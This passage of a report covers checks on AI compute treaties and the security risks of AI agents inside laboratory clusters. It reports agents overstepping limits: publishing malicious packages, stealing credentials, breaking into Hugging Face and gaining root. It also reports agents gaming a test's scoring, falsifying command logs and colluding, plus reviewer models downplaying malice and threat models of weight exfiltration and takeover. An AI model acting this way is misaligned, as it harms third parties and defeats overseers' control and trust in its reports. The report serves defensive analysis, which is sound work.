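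H = ((r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>min</sub>) × D + ΔE) / r<sub>hidden</sub>

D is the number of declared operations, and r<sub>min</sub> and r<sub>max</sub> are the least and most energy an honest operation could plausibly use. ΔE is the uncertainty about energy used for other purposes, such as cooling, and r<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation needs. If a declared operation could honestly use 1 or 1.5 units of energy, an owner who runs it with 1 unit can use the other half unit for hidden work without drawing suspicion. The hidden work also has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

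For Nvidia A100 GPUs, the researchers calculated that power readings alone might not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the owner may use a faster format for the hidden work. This limit combines worst-case values that might never occur together, but one actual schedule hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Strict extra requirements, including re-running the declared work under the observed operating conditions, reduced the limit to 0.059. In a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, that would still equal the output of about 5,900 GPUs.

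Power readings seem better at revealing what kind of work a GPU is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 GPU and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

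The detector depends on honest recordings from the owner's hardware. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The detector then missed a run in which training and inference shared the GPU, and permitted work set off no false alarms that might have revealed the problem. The tests used one small model and didn't include an owner who adjusted the hidden work to fool the detector.

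### Re-running work when neither side trusts the other's machines

The inspector can ask for a sample of the declared work to be rerun, but the owner won't put its weights on the inspector's computers without protection. Cankaya proposes a small auditing room inside the owner's data centre, connected to the outside only by a few controlled links. It would contain three clusters with different hardware and software: one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only if their outputs agreed.

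Few governments could make a fast AI chip they fully trusted. The inspector could instead use an untrusted chip for the heavy calculations and a small, simple computer to control it. The computer gives the chip the inputs but not the result the owner claimed, so a compromised chip can't just return that result without doing the calculation.

A small sample is enough, as with replay checks by an honest company. If 3,000 random checks find no false record, the inspector can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false. Cankaya argues that this suits a treaty, because an owner that wants to keep cheating secret has to avoid detection every time. But a mismatch might come from a software fault or a stray particle that flipped a bit. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, or a cheat could blame a malfunction.

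### Checking that memory holds nothing else

A hidden model has to be stored somewhere, so an inspector could make the owner fill a server's memory with specified random-looking numbers, which would leave no room for the model. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes experiments with this method by the engineering company Amodo Design.

The inspector sends a starting value, and the server uses it to calculate a number for each location in memory. The number for location n is

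L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p<sub>1</sub>) ‖ … ‖ L(p<sub>k</sub>)),

where H is a hash function and p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>k</sub> are locations whose numbers the server has already calculated. The inspector then asks for numbers from random locations and allows very little time for each reply. A server that had discarded a number to save space would have to recalculate a long chain of others first. In Amodo's setup, the server's main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in the millisecond allowed, but replacing a missing number took at least 65,536.

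Based on tests on H200 hardware, Amodo estimated that wiping the working memory of one GB200 server tray, a newer Nvidia design, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. Less than a gibibyte should remain unwiped, which is too little for a large model but enough for malicious software or an encryption key. The inspector also has to wipe every connected device at the same time, or the owner could move hidden data from one to another. After the wipe, a network tap could record everything the owner loaded back in.

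### What cryptographic proofs cost in 2026

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a shared auditing room. It lets an owner convince an inspector that a particular calculation gave a particular result, without revealing the weights or other private data, and without either side having to trust the other's hardware. The owner first publishes a short fingerprint that commits it to specific weights, then expresses the model's calculation as a huge set of equations. The proof must pass random checks on those equations, which a false claim would almost certainly fail.

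Checking a proof usually takes seconds at most, but making one is expensive. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected these costs:

| Work proved | Time or speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| One fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times the normal time | One A100 GPU |
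| Text from GPT-2, with 124 million weights | 174 tokens a minute | Ordinary processors |
| Text from Gemma 3, with 270 million weights | 86 tokens a minute | Ordinary processors |
| Text from Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |

The last figure, from a company called Attestable, is far ahead of the others. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* explains that the figure comes from early tests on a single sequence of 16,000 tokens. By 12 August, Attestable had not revealed which proof system it used, so outsiders couldn't judge how hard its proofs were to fake.

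Memory is another limit. Xia and colleagues found that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights took 45 gigabytes of memory, too much for a 40-gigabyte GPU. An 80-gigabyte GPU finished the proof in 327 seconds.

Proving every step of a large training run would take too much computation, but spot checks of inference may be practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could make about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If none failed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the declared requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs, if the computation per proof continues to grow with model size as it has so far.

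A valid proof doesn't show what else the data centre ran. Kimpson and colleagues note that a "hollow" model can pass proofs of inference using little compute, which could leave the owner with spare chips for hidden work. Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, so their results can differ slightly from a GPU's rounded calculations. Until they reproduce that rounding, a hash of the proved output may not match the hash from a network tap.

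### What the owner could lose

An inspector could use the gateway device's hashes to spy on a model's answers. If the device hashed every token separately and the rest of each packet were predictable, the inspector could hash every possible token in advance and look up the matches, since a typical model has only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip could, within a month, work out sequences of meaningful text shorter than about seven tokens. They suggest hashing at least ten tokens together.

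The auditing room is a greater risk, because the inspector's programmable machines would handle the owner's weights and customer data there. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter. The inspector's machine could send one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, since the missing result would itself be a signal, so the two sides would need a limit on unexplained faults. The owner could also re-send each result through its own equipment to remove hidden signals in the light or its timing, while the inspector checked that the content was unchanged.

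### Whether the layers would be enough

Baker and colleagues expect that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that several together would give strong assurance. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they think determined owners could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about the technology. They call a mutually trusted facility for re-running work "a tall order" and expect many other checks to be hard to make reliable against a well-funded state. They still think states could verify many agreements, even soon, if they let inspectors into their data centres. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far devices can replace inspectors' access.

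The 2026 work partly backs both sides. The power measurements support the doubts about simple meters, while the designs without shared chips might avoid the trust problem but are still only proposals. The six layers are also not fully independent, because taps, power sensors and memory checks all assume that someone guards the building. An owner who installed one hidden cable might weaken several of them at once.

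None of these devices can find a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the factory, sending inspectors to count them and installing cameras to check that they aren't moved. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might also reveal a secret site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, although these work only if someone inside decides to speak.

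## AI agents that use, write or administer the infrastructure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as writing code, running commands and reading the results. Laboratories now run agents on their own clusters, sometimes thousands at once. One of these agents may do harm because an outsider has manipulated it, because its training gave it aims the developer didn't intend, or because it pursues an ordinary task by means nobody approved. How much harm it can do depends on what it can access.

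### Users, authors and administrators

An AI agent might only use the cluster, submitting jobs to a scheduler as a researcher would. It might write code for the ML framework or for cluster software such as the scheduler or the GPU driver, or it might administer servers with root access. Each role gives the agent access that a human attacker would have to break in to get.

| Agent's role | Comparable attacker | What the agent can affect | What it can't affect without a further flaw |
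|---|---|---|---|
| User | Malicious code in a job | The weights, data, credentials and logs its jobs handle | Other users' files and the operating-system kernel's records |
| Author | An intruder in the build system | Every machine that installs its code | Machines that run independently written software |
| Administrator | An intruder with root | Every job on its servers | Machines it doesn't administer |

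An agent that writes part of a scheduler may have no account on the servers that run it, but its code will run there with the scheduler's privileges and carry the laboratory's genuine signature.

The agent's access is legitimate, so an alarm designed to detect break-ins may not go off. Agents also work quickly, so a harmful change can take effect before anyone reads it. A laboratory often runs many copies of one model, and a fault from training is present in every copy, whereas human employees rarely all have the same weakness.

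### Whether AI has to write new infrastructure code

Buck Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* that the risk depends heavily on whether agents can remain ordinary users. He imagines a company running 200,000 copies of a model that programs better than any person and thinks 30 times as fast, and supposes that the copies are conspiring against the company. He thinks the most plausible failures are that the model exfiltrates its own weights, that the company can no longer see what is happening in its data centres, or that the model takes control of the company.

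In his more optimistic case, the agents have roughly the permissions of a human ML researcher. They submit jobs, and a scheduler and hypervisor that they didn't write confine those jobs. In the pessimistic case, the company needs the agents to rewrite its routers, scheduler, operating-system kernel and drivers, which gives the agents many more places to hide a flaw.

Shlegeris considers even the first case very dangerous. An agent with access to a model's weights might start unauthorised copies of the model without breaking any access rule. An agent that prepares training data could poison it. He also doubts that today's cloud security would withstand the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of years of human work.

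He gives several reasons why a company might let agents change the infrastructure. New hardware needs new code, and owners can program some recent network equipment. Agents might make the existing software much faster. A company might also want to replace commercial software because it fears that foreign governments know of flaws in it. Or it might need new code quickly because it has decided to rebuild a data centre for better physical security.

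Another reason is that companies may isolate AI agents less than they isolate human researchers. Companies give researchers separate containers or machines partly so that they don't disrupt one another's work. This wastes some computing power but saves people's time. If AI labour is plentiful and chips are scarce, the company may prefer to put many agents on one server and let them coordinate. It would then find it much harder to track what information passes between them.

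Shlegeris guesses that most of the gains in training efficiency will come from code that isn't security-critical, such as new GPU kernels and model designs. Treating this code as not security-critical is reasonable if the concern is who can access what, but less so if the concern is sabotage, because a kernel's author can change a model's calculations without any extra permissions. An attacker can also use a kernel to start a Rowhammer attack.

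AI's role seems to be growing, but the available evidence doesn't show which of the two cases laboratories are heading for. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be one or two years from building its own successor. OpenAI already uses coding agents internally, and in 2026 it had its models search critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities. Finding flaws brings agents closer to the code that Shlegeris worries about, even if they don't write the repairs.

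Knowing the share of all code that AI writes would not settle the question, because a company could have AI write nearly all its experiments and still leave the scheduler to people. Shlegeris remains unsure, and found that infrastructure engineers at AI companies mostly hadn't considered the problem.

The distinction matters for human review. His 200,000 fast copies would do the work of about 6 million programmers. If that work produced one change per programmer per day, and each change took a person ten minutes to review, the company would need 125,000 full-time reviewers. People can't review that much code, but they could still review a scheduler and a hypervisor that seldom change.

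### Packages that agents published

By 2026, AI agents had done some of what the criminals behind the LiteLLM and Lightning attacks did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a test of its hacking skills. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to access more of its infrastructure.

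Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access open. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that the package index was real, in which case publishing there would be "NOT okay", but it ended with the wrong conclusion that everything was simulated. Anthropic later identified biased reasoning and recklessness as causes of the attack (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*).

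PyPI's systems removed the package automatically. Anthropic discovered what its model had done only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. The review also found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to two other organisations.

In a larger case, on 11 May 2026, agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, the Ruby equivalent of PyPI. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a total of more than 2,000 for the month, and that the campaign also ran code on a documentation site's servers. RubyGems had to suspend new registrations, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

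In September, three researchers attributed the packages to internal OpenAI agents. Willison (2026) explains their reasons in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the code looked machine-written. The packages also fetched files similar to those fetched in another incident, for which OpenAI had accepted responsibility. Willison finds this last point the most convincing.

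The News International's *OpenAI agents uploaded ‘hundreds of malicious packages’ during testing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply, which acknowledged that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet but said this was for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. Much of the data they collected was public, but Willison notes that some packages also tried to steal access keys, and it isn't clear whether they succeeded. The researchers said OpenAI had not told RubyGems of its role.

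### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained root on at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

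The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat, though some were also trying to find solutions to particular tasks.

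The test partly explains this. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when given ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

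The investigation was narrow. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, agreed a list of seven questions with them, and could redact non-public information. The investigators could not run the internal model responsible for most of the activity. Their report still contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, but it can't show whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

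### Commands on OpenAI's own research computers

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own cluster. METR's investigation did not cover this, so OpenAI is the only source for this account. From 9 July, one job replaced a trusted container image in an internal store with an image it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run the replacement. This was a supply-chain attack inside the laboratory, and the usual check against such a swap is to pin the image's hash.

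On 19 July, agents gained root access to a server in the research cluster and could move to connected systems. In a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the internal package service. Agents that day also gained full administrative control of a Kubernetes cluster and access to credentials for the services that manage OpenAI's secrets and user identities.

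OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, began rebuilding the cluster, and reported no effect on customer data. These agents had become administrators after starting as ordinary users of a test environment, so a security plan can't assume that an agent will keep the role the laboratory gave it.

OpenAI's monitoring had worked at least partly, but the people who received the earlier alerts underestimated them. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, which staff traced to the test, but they advised that the test could continue. In early July they found that agents had taken over the package service. They repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

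### The AI Security Institute's test

A December 2026 test suggests that newer models are better at this kind of attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network that the British government institute has built. Its designers did not plant a way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

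Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars in computing. The conditions favoured the model because the institute had turned off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

These conditions make the result a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public version. The conditions are closer to those inside an AI laboratory, which may turn off safeguards to measure a model's abilities and has to give its agents some access. But a laboratory should have defenders watching, and the test doesn't show how the models would have done against them.

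The low cost is also a problem for RAND's scale of attackers, on which skill and budget rise together. Fifty dollars is far below the 1,000-dollar limit for an amateur, but an attacker who obtained such a model without its safeguards could have skills well above that category.

### Permissions, approvals and keys

Some defences against dishonest employees also apply to agents. One is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its work needs. Before the July incident, many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for the internal package service. OpenAI has since removed that credential and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation. It is also adding controls to stop jobs from changing their own network limits.

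Agents may make least privilege easier to enforce. People resent having to request permission for every file, and administrators often give them broad access to save time. Redwood Research points out that an agent can go through tedious procedures with little difficulty. But this benefit disappears if a company removes the barriers between agents to save computing power.

Another defence is to require two people to approve important actions, as the SL5 draft does for critical operations involving the most valuable models. An agent could prepare such an action but not approve it. The agent must not administer the system that enforces the rule. In the October LiteLLM attack, the two-person rule was a setting that the intruder could have changed with the stolen account.

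Signing keys need similar separation. An agent that writes framework code should not be able to sign the release, and neither should a job it starts. Otherwise its code can reach the servers with a valid signature before anyone has reviewed it. Where keys are stored also matters. If the key left behind at OpenAI had been in a hardware security module, the later agents could not have found a usable copy.

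OpenAI concludes that its controls have to be independent of one another, because agents may find a flaw in any one of them or attack the controls directly. This repeats RAND's advice about layers of security, which is harder to follow if the same model helps to write every layer.

### Reviewers that share the author's faults

Two-person approval works because two people rarely make the same mistake or join the same plot. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves a harmful change with probability p. The chance that both do so is

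p<sup>2</sup> + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If p is 1% and the reviewers are independent, ρ is 0 and the chance is 1 in 10,000. If ρ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 1 in 200. If both always make the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and the second reviewer adds nothing. Nobody has published a value of ρ for agents reviewing infrastructure code, but two copies of one model probably have a high one.

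Agents that cooperate deliberately are a separate danger. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90% quickly joined the attack, although many recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. A plot involving hundreds of human employees would probably leak.

METR's own work also shows the weakness of using a related model as a reviewer. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In one case, an AI reviewer failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, and a second AI reviewer then suggested that the first had exaggerated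 the problem. METR saw no evidence that either reviewer did this on purpose, but an investigator who read only the summaries would have been misled.

A model from another developer may be a better reviewer, though models trained on similar text can still share blind spots. Simple programs that apply fixed rules avoid this problem. A bandwidth cap, for example, applies whether or not a reviewer finds an agent's explanation convincing.

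Laboratories can also read much of an agent's reasoning, an advantage that employers lack. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work on the most advanced models, since they relied on it for hard tasks. It added that real monitoring systems varied in quality and that agents could disable or fool them. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it made this judgement with hindsight, and staff had already let the test continue after one alert.

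Records of an agent's actions are less reliable if the agent can alter the machine that produces them. METR found falsified command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it noticed were small tests, though it could not rule out having missed more elaborate ones. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but none affected the logs its monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI was referring only to other runs, such as those during training. A monitor outside the agent's machine could at least record network connections independently.

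The SL5 draft sets no measures specifically against misaligned models acting as insiders, but Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against states substantially overlap with defences against such models. This is partly true, because two of the draft's rules would restrict a dishonest agent as well as a spy. One keeps experiments run by AI models outside the weight enclaves, and the other requires the laboratory to test and sign all code before it runs inside them.

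The overlap is smaller for the draft's rules on staff. The draft sorts people into five levels of sensitivity and prescribes interviews, confidentiality agreements and restrictions after they leave, which have no obvious equivalent for a model. The bandwidth cap protects against only part of the threat. If the agent is one of the protected models, its weights stay inside the enclave while its commands go out to the rest of the laboratory's network. The cap can stop the agent from sending out terabytes of weights, but a command that changes the scheduler may be only a few hundred bytes long.
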